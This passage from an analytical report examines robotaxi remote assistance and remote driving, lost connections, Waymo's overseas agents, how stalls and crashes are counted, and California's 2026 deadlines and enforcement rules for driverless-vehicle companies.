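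Markey's office argues that a slow link could still lead an agent to give outdated advice, and cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay would be dangerous for remote assistance. At 30 mph a car travels about 13 feet (4 metres) in 300 milliseconds, which matters a lot to a remote driver but much less to an agent whose car brakes itself.

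The worst delay also matters more than the typical one. Markey asked for both, but Waymo supplied only medians, so half of its messages take longer than the published values, by an unknown amount. A crowd or a power cut is likely to produce the longest delays just when many cars need help. If the picture is several seconds old, an agent could approve a path that somebody has since walked into, and the car's own check would be the only protection.

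### Lost links

The companies gave similar accounts of what happens if the connection fails. Waymo said its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Aurora said a truck that gets no reply would make a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the freeway. Motional said its cars move to a safe position, or stay in one, and stop. Nuro said only that a car would "come to a safe state".

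Markey's office slightly overstates the case when it treats these answers as evidence that the cars depend on remote staff because they stop working when they can't reach anyone. A company may stop a car that is working properly because it can no longer monitor the car or talk to the passenger, which was roughly Motional's explanation. But if cars stop whenever they lose their connection, one mobile network outage could stop many of them at once.

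A link that fails in the middle of a session is harder to handle. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, by Leon Brettin and three co-authors, works through the example of a car that calls a remote operator because it can't drive through a construction site alone. The operator guides or drives it between the barriers, but the connection fails halfway.

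Something in the car now has to stop it. The obvious choice is its automated driving system, but the car requested help because that system was not designed for the site. If the system can stop safely there, it is unclear why it needed the operator. If it can't, the operator has taken the car somewhere it has no dependable backup. The car might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind runs into it.

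Brettin and his co-authors propose that an operator should guide or drive a car only where the car could reach an acceptable stop without a connection. They suggest a separate on-board system used only to make that stop. In their example, the car's driving system can handle a highway only in dry weather, while the stopping system can also handle rain but not snow. A remote operator may then help in rain, but the authorities might keep the car off the road in winter, when snow is likely.

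Simply braking in a straight line would not be enough. In earlier simulations, some of the same researchers varied how hard a disconnected car braked on a city street and how quickly the driver behind reacted, and judged the method unsafe because of the risk of a rear-end collision. Other researchers have suggested keeping enough clear road ahead for the car to brake, slowing down as the connection worsens, or planning routes through areas with good coverage. These measures make a bad stop less likely, but carmakers can't guarantee a connection because they don't control the mobile network.

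The proposal's main advantage is that engineers would no longer have to prove that the connection won't fail, only that the car can cope when it does. The drawback is that remote help could no longer let a car drive in places where its software struggles. Brettin and his co-authors concede that the stopping system would amount to Level 4 automation, and they have not designed or tested one. One of them works for Vay, a company that runs remotely driven vehicles and would be bound by the restriction, though it would benefit from the simpler safety argument.

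The rule would permit most of what Waymo describes if its cars can stop safely wherever an agent sends them. The 2026 incidents involving closed freeway lanes are a reason to doubt this, because a car that has mistaken a construction zone for open road may be able to brake but has no good basis for choosing where to stop.

### Whether remote staff should drive

Tesla allows remote driving only as a last resort. An operator takes over once the car is almost or completely stationary, and the software checks the connection and the car's condition, then limits the speed to 10 mph. Tesla argues that this lets it move a badly placed car promptly instead of waiting for police or its own crew.

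The low speed makes this argument fairly strong. At 10 mph a car takes about seven seconds to clear 100 feet, enough to get out of most junctions, and it travels only about four feet during a 300-millisecond delay. A short remote move might have spared the officer in Austin from climbing into a Waymo car. It would not help with every fault, because Tesla's driving system has to give the operator access. If that system has frozen, the operator may have to reboot it first or send someone to the car.

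Waymo rejects remote driving and told Markey that it had never used the practice, unlike some unnamed American and Chinese competitors. But it has built a tool for getting a stopped car off a high-speed road. An agent on the Event Response Team can prompt the car to creep from the lane beside the shoulder onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. By February, Waymo had used the tool only in training. It comes close to remote driving under the British definition. Waymo did not intend the tool for city junctions, where most of its stranded cars have been.

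The arguments against remote driving grow stronger with speed and fleet size. A remote driver sees only what the cameras show, and a dropped connection leaves the car without a driver. An attacker could also take over the controls. Aurora points out that its trucks have no remote steering function, so nobody inside or outside the company can steer them that way. Remote driving would also take more staff time during a surge in requests. An agent who spends five minutes moving one car could have answered five one-minute questions.

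Remote driving makes sense for a single car stuck in a junction or a live lane, over a short distance and at walking or jogging pace. Companies that use it still need enough staff to answer questions, and cars that can reach the kerb on their own.

### Whether agents should work abroad

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, and no other company in Markey's inquiry uses staff abroad. He asked NHTSA to investigate remote assistance, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). His office announced that he would introduce a bill with standards for agents' location, qualifications and connection delays. Markey is a Democrat, but Buddy Carter, a Republican member of the House, has also raised concerns about remote assistance, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*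 (2026).

The main objections from Markey's office are that the link is slower, that foreign law may govern how the centre protects its data and systems, and that the agents hold Philippine driving licences. The slower link matters little for advice. The concern about foreign law is more serious, though Waymo says that it encrypts the connection and that agents use company devices and can open only the tools they have qualified for.

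One objection is that overseas agents may not hold a US driving licence, and an agent who doesn't know American rules may misread an American street. Waymo replies that it trains its overseas agents in local road rules and retrains all agents every six months. The school-bus case doesn't settle the dispute, since Markey's office did not know whether the agent who made the mistake held a US licence. A sensible requirement would be for agents to pass an exam on the rules of each place where they advise cars. Overseas agents could pass it, and US agents might also need to take it before advising cars in another state.

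Police have a different concern, that miscommunication with remote assistants can waste time in an emergency. Bot Auto, the driverless-truck company, has promised to use only American remote assistants, who can switch on a truck's hazard lights or help shut it down when an officer asks. The Trucker's *Bot Auto to use U.S.-based remote assistants for its autonomous trucking operations* reports that Major Omar Villarreal of the Texas Department of Public Safety supports the promise for this reason. Waymo can reply that its Event Response Team, which deals with police, works entirely in the United States, but this means that fewer than half of its agents take calls from police and dispatchers. In a citywide emergency, the staff in the Philippines could clear the requests from the cars while the hotline stayed overloaded.

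Waymo argues that overseas centres help it run a service round the clock and keep working if one site fails. The time difference also helps with staffing. When the requests surged in San Francisco at 5 pm on 20 December, it was 9 am the next day in Manila, when extra staff are much easier to find than in the middle of an American night. Other companies get some of the same protection from several American centres, and Waymo itself has two American locations.

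Waymo depends on one distant country for half its agents, which is a risk. If a storm or a cable fault cut off both Philippine cities, about 35 agents would remain for 3,000 cars, or 86 cars each. They might manage on a quiet day, but during an emergency in an American city, requests for help would pile up much faster than Waymo could train replacements.

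## What is counted and what regulators require

The number of remote agents a robotaxi fleet needs depends on how often its cars get stuck, which only the companies know. Regulators, cities, journalists and databases all have related counts, but one covers collisions, another two-minute stops and another calls to 911, so the totals can't be added together.

### Federal reports

A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report crashes that involve automated driving systems. It doesn't apply when a robotaxi holds up a fire engine for 20 minutes without crashing.

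The order also misses some collisions caused by a bad stop. Companies must report the more serious crashes within five days. They used to report all the others monthly, but since NHTSA amended the order, they must do so only if the damage exceeds $1,000 and the driverless vehicle either hit the other vehicle or was the only one involved. AAMVA (2026), an association of motor vehicle agencies, warned that this could hide crashes in which a system failed to avoid an approaching vehicle. It could also hide a minor crash in which a driver rear-ends a stalled robotaxi. California ties its own crash reports to the federal order, so they have the same gap.

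Recall filings describe failures in more detail, but their vehicle counts are easy to misread. KWQC's *Waymo is recalling thousands of robotaxis. Here’s why* (2026) reported that Waymo was pulling almost 4,000 robotaxis off the roads. That was the number of cars with the faulty software, and Waymo had only restricted their use of freeways. The filing listed 13 events.

### California's two definitions of a stoppage

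The CPUC counts stops of at least two minutes that need outside help, such as the 1,593 during the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025. The detailed reports are still confidential.

In 2026 the California DMV added its own count of "immobilizations". Companies testing driverless cars report them monthly, and companies with a commercial deployment permit report them quarterly. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) set 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly reports. These should cover July to September, so they should include the cars that got stuck near the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July.

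For each immobilisation, the company reports the time, place, speed limit, length of the stop and how the car was moved. California DMV's *Vehicle Immobilizations Reporting Template* also has codes for the worst kinds of stop, in which a car blocks an emergency vehicle or a fire station, stands on rail tracks, interferes with an active emergency, or is stuck within 50 metres of another of the company's stuck cars. It has no code for blocking a bus. The 50-metre code would apply to a jam like Cruise's on Gough Street in 2022, but not to the other cars that the same fault stopped across the city that night.

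The form also has no code for the cause. A related form, California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template*, has codes for causes such as software, weather, construction and loss of communication, but companies use it for vehicles with a person in the driver's seat. For a driverless car, a reader can learn that the network failed only if the company mentioned it in the narrative box.

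A bigger problem is that it is unclear which stops count. The form measures the minutes until a person at the scene or a remote driver drives the car. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the new rules, also describes the definition in terms of "manual intervention". If a car blocks a junction for half an hour and then drives itself away once a remote assistant has answered, the stop may therefore not count. This is not entirely clear, because the form lists a remote assistant's command among the ways to move a car.

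On the evening of 20 December, the car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of the 1,593 stoppages the CPUC counted. If the DMV's count leaves those out, it would show about 64 immobilisations for the same evening. Someone comparing an old CPUC figure with a new DMV one might conclude that Waymo had nearly solved the problem.

A time limit would be clearer. A bill before the California Legislature in its 2023–24 session defined an immobilisation as a stop in an active traffic lane for 180 seconds, or a shorter time if the DMV chose one, and excluded stops for passengers and deliveries.

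The DMV also collects each company's driverless miles for the same quarter, which has the clear advantage of letting it calculate a rate per mile. The rule requires companies to send the reports to the DMV but doesn't require anyone to publish them.

### City logs, the press and incident registries

City logs record harm that the companies' figures leave out, such as a delayed train or an hour dispatchers spent on hold. But the logs miss many incidents, as San Francisco found.

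Texas now also has a statewide channel for public complaints about automated vehicles, run by the state's motor vehicle department (TxDMV, 2026). Companies have needed state authorisation to run these vehicles commercially since 28 May 2026. The department asks people to report serious safety concerns, so a driver delayed ten minutes behind a robotaxi may not report it.

Journalists can combine records that no single agency holds. For an investigation in June 2026, CNN reviewed government records, police reports and lawsuits, and described problems including close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. According to a summary by SFist (2026), CNN found that driverless vehicles were creating new problems that cities, regulators and emergency crews were still struggling to address. This is good evidence that the problems extend beyond a single city or a single night. The investigation can't provide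 a rate, because police reports don't cover trips without incidents.

Incident registries collect press stories into databases, and they are useful for finding cases but hopeless for counting them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs one with AI-generated summaries:

- OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Cause Emergency Disruptions and Traffic Chaos* (2026) is a single entry that combines sleeping passengers, medical emergencies and traffic jams in several cities.
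- OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Ambulance in Austin, Raising Safety Concerns* (2026) is dated 28 April, eight weeks after the event.
- OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026) covers one car.

A registry of robot incidents has the same problem. The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* records all the 4 July incidents as one case, including the two cars that drove over fireworks. A count of entries would therefore give that night the same weight as the single car in Dallas. The 4 July case relies on four press reports and no official document.

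### Rates worth calculating

A rate is meaningful only if the events and the miles or trips come from the same vehicles over the same period. Very few published figures meet that condition.

Aurora's do. Nearly ten hours of beacon time over more than 500,000 miles works out at a little over one minute per 1,000 miles.

Waymo's figures for the power cut also roughly match. By the company's count, people had to go and move 64 of the 829 cars in the affected area, or about one in 13. That rate comes from one very bad evening and can't represent an ordinary day.

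Dividing Austin's incident reports by Waymo's national trip count does not give a meaningful incident rate. Austin logged 248 reports about driverless vehicles between 2023 and April 2026, and Waymo provides more than 500,000 trips a week, or 26 million a year, which works out to about one report for every 105,000 trips. But the reports come from one city, cover several companies and about three years, and include collisions as well as stalls, while the trips are one company's across the whole country in a single year. Austin's true rate per trip is probably much higher, because the city has only a small share of those trips, but nobody can work out how much higher.

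### Waymo's crash record

Companies usually respond to complaints about stalls by pointing to their crash record, and Waymo's is very good. Turnbull (2026) reported the company's latest figures in *Waymo makes case for robotaxi safety citing its data, including in Atlanta*. They cover more than 271 million driverless miles from September 2020 to June 2026. Waymo says that, compared with human drivers over the same distance, it had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, 82 percent fewer that set off an airbag, 93 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 86 percent fewer injury crashes with cyclists.

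Kristofer Kusano, a researcher at Waymo, said his team adjusted the human figures for vehicle type, road type and area. The human data come from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, while Waymo's cars record every one, so if anything the comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are. The main limitation is that the comparison mostly covers surface streets, so it provides little evidence about the freeways where Waymo had so much trouble in 2026.

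A July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, provides some independent support. It found that Waymo's rate of crashes serious enough to report to the police was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. This doesn't contradict Waymo's 95 percent figure, because the institute counted a broader range of crashes.

The institute found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo cars 40 percent less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. If Waymo's cautious stops regularly surprised other drivers, its cars should have been rear-ended more often than human-driven ones. The stops are therefore probably not causing many collisions, at least on city streets.

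Crash records don't measure how much driverless cars obstruct other road users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has one serious crash over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20, and that it also blocks ambulances 50 times. Suppose one of those delays harms a patient as badly as a serious crash would. The fleet's serious-crash rate is still 95 percent lower than the human rate, because it doesn't include harm caused by delays.

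But the 19 avoided crashes count too, and in this example the city is much better off with the robotaxis. Critics who cite a blocked ambulance as proof that robotaxis are unsafe overall make the opposite mistake. It would take a very large number of harmful blockages to outweigh a crash reduction that large, and nobody has produced evidence of that many.

A city rarely has to choose between preventing crashes and keeping roads clear. Waymo could answer its hotline faster or tow its cars sooner without causing more crashes. The useful comparison is between the current fleet and the same fleet with better support.

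A comparison with human drivers would also help, but no agency counts how often they break down, double-park or freeze in front of ambulances. Robotaxis might block fewer streets per mile than human drivers do, but a server failure can stop many robotaxis at once, which doesn't happen with human drivers.

### California's deadlines

California has gone furthest in setting time limits. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the new rules, which were approved on 28 April. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The table lists what California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires of a robotaxi company.

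| Duty | Time allowed | What the limit leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up calls to a dedicated emergency line | 30 seconds | How long the call then takes |
| Answer an official who uses the car's voice link | 30 seconds | How long the conversation then takes |
| Order cars to leave or avoid an emergency area | 2 minutes from the official's message | When the cars are actually out |
| Give an official the information needed to send such messages | 30 business days from the request | Emergencies in the meantime |
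| Pass a police notice of a traffic violation to the DMV | 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | What the DMV does about it |
| Report immobilised cars | Every quarter | Publication |
| Get an immobilised car out of the road | No limit | Everything |

The 30-second rule would have made a big difference during the December power cut, when San Francisco's dispatchers spent an average of five minutes on each call to Waymo, mostly on hold. Officers in Austin said they sometimes needed up to three minutes to reach a remote agent, according to *Emergency First Responders Say Waymos Are Getting Worse*. The rule also requires the person who answers to be aware of the car's situation, so a call centre that only takes messages would not comply. It has no exception for a citywide emergency, when a company is most likely to miss the deadline.

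A car can still block the street after the company answers the phone. According to the OECD entry on the Dallas explosion, the blockage lasted more than three minutes, partly because a remote worker asked the officer for identification. California requires companies to have staff who can stop a car, move it as an official directs or let the official move it, but sets no deadline for doing so.

The time limits also apply only to calls from officials. There is no deadline for the control room to answer a robotaxi waiting at a dark traffic light. In a surge, a company could meet its legal deadlines by moving agents from the cars' requests to officials' calls, which would leave more cars stopped in the road.

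The two-minute rule has a similar weakness. According to the DMV's announcement, any car already inside the area must leave, but the regulation only requires the company to issue the order within two minutes. The company can therefore meet the deadline while a stalled car stays in the area.

The definitions in California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* allow officials to send a message by any common means of communication and to identify a place in any normal way, such as by street address. The messages San Francisco sent to robotaxi companies during the December power cut, asking them to avoid a building fire, would probably qualify.

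The rule is harder to apply to the 4 July fireworks, because the article defines an emergency as sudden and unexpected, and a display that the city has advertised for weeks does not fit that definition. Officials could perhaps have declared an area once the crowds had trapped the shuttle buses, but by then the robotaxis were trapped too. The rule was also only three days old, and companies have 30 business days to set up the messages after an official asks for them.

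The emergency deadlines apply only to vehicles rated below 10,001 pounds (4.5 tonnes), so heavy trucks are exempt from all of them. The same rules opened California to driverless trucks.

Some of the less prominent requirements may do more to prevent stalls. A company applying to deploy driverless cars must certify that it monitors them over a redundant communications network, and describe what happens when the link fails. It must explain how a car with a failed driving system would stop and, "to the extent practicable", get clear of traffic lanes. It must also describe how it tests its plans for incidents, for example with simulations or dry runs, and report both its average and maximum communication delays to the DMV.

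### Tickets without fines

Since 1 July, police in California have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration documents, hands it to company staff who come to the scene, or sends it to the company. The company must forward it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the car was putting people in danger. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that a company that fails to forward a notice on time could lose its permit.

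The notice carries no fine. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon safety specialist, told ABC7 News in *Driverless cars can now get citations* that even a fine of several hundred dollars would mean little to a big company, and that keeping a tally might be enough. He said that what matters is "what happens" as a result. That seems right, since a hundred notices about cars stopped in junctions would give the DMV a record it could act on. But officers need time to write them, and San Francisco's experience with incident reports suggests that many won't have it.

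### What the industry objected to

The DMV changed its draft in several places after companies complained. Its statement of reasons accepts most of the objections that bear on stalls.

Companies opposed reporting every "disengagement", meaning every time a test driver switches off the driving system. They argued that many are routine and provide little information about safety. The DMV agreed and replaced disengagement reports with reports of system failures. This was sensible, because counting every disengagement would have made a company look bad for having cautious test drivers who take over early.

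The draft would also have required a permit for each remote assistant. Companies replied that assistants don't drive, and the DMV added that frequent staff turnover would make the permits a burden. The DMV kept the permit requirement only for remote drivers. Little is lost by dropping it for assistants, since a permit is mainly a check on someone's driving record, and the trouble in San Francisco came from having too few assistants.

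The change to the two-minute rule matters more. Companies argued that the draft demanded more than the state law behind it, and the DMV changed the wording to match the law, which requires a company to order its cars out within two minutes but not to get them out in that time. The objection was fair, because a company can't guarantee that a car will get off a gridlocked street in two minutes. The DMV could have addressed it by adding a second, longer deadline for the cars to leave, but it didn't.

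Makers of vehicles without a steering wheel worried that they would be required to let officials move the vehicles. Under the final rule, police and firefighters must have access to an override only if the vehicle has one.

### Enforcement

The DMV can now limit a company's fleet size, area or hours, or require a person in each car, without suspending its permit. It normally has to give 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which means a substantial likelihood of severe injury before it could finish an investigation. The company can then ask for a hearing within three weeks, but the restriction stays in place until the DMV is satisfied.

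California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026 is the most prominent use of these powers so far. Waymo's cars had driven into closed lanes near road crews, which fits the definition of an imminent hazard well. Ordinary obstruction, such as a fleet blocking buses every week, would be much harder to fit into that definition, so the DMV would probably have to give 30 days' notice and build a case from immobilisation reports and police notices.

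### Federal, international and British rules

The federal government has so far relied on recalls and pressure, such as NHTSA's July 2026 letter to developers. Neither has set a deadline for answering a call or clearing a lane. A bill announced that month would require emergency response plans.

The United Nations regulation on automated driving is not yet in force. Its provisions on disrupting traffic and responding to officials' instructions set no numerical time limits.

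The system set up by Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is not yet fully in place. Under the Act, a company that runs vehicles with nobody responsible on board will need an operator licence, and government inspectors will be able to investigate incidents. When ministers brought forward pilot services in 2025, they planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. Until then, companies can apply for permits to carry passengers. Before granting one, ministers must consult the emergency services and road authorities that the service is likely to affect. The Act leaves detailed duties to later regulations and sets no deadline for moving a stopped car.
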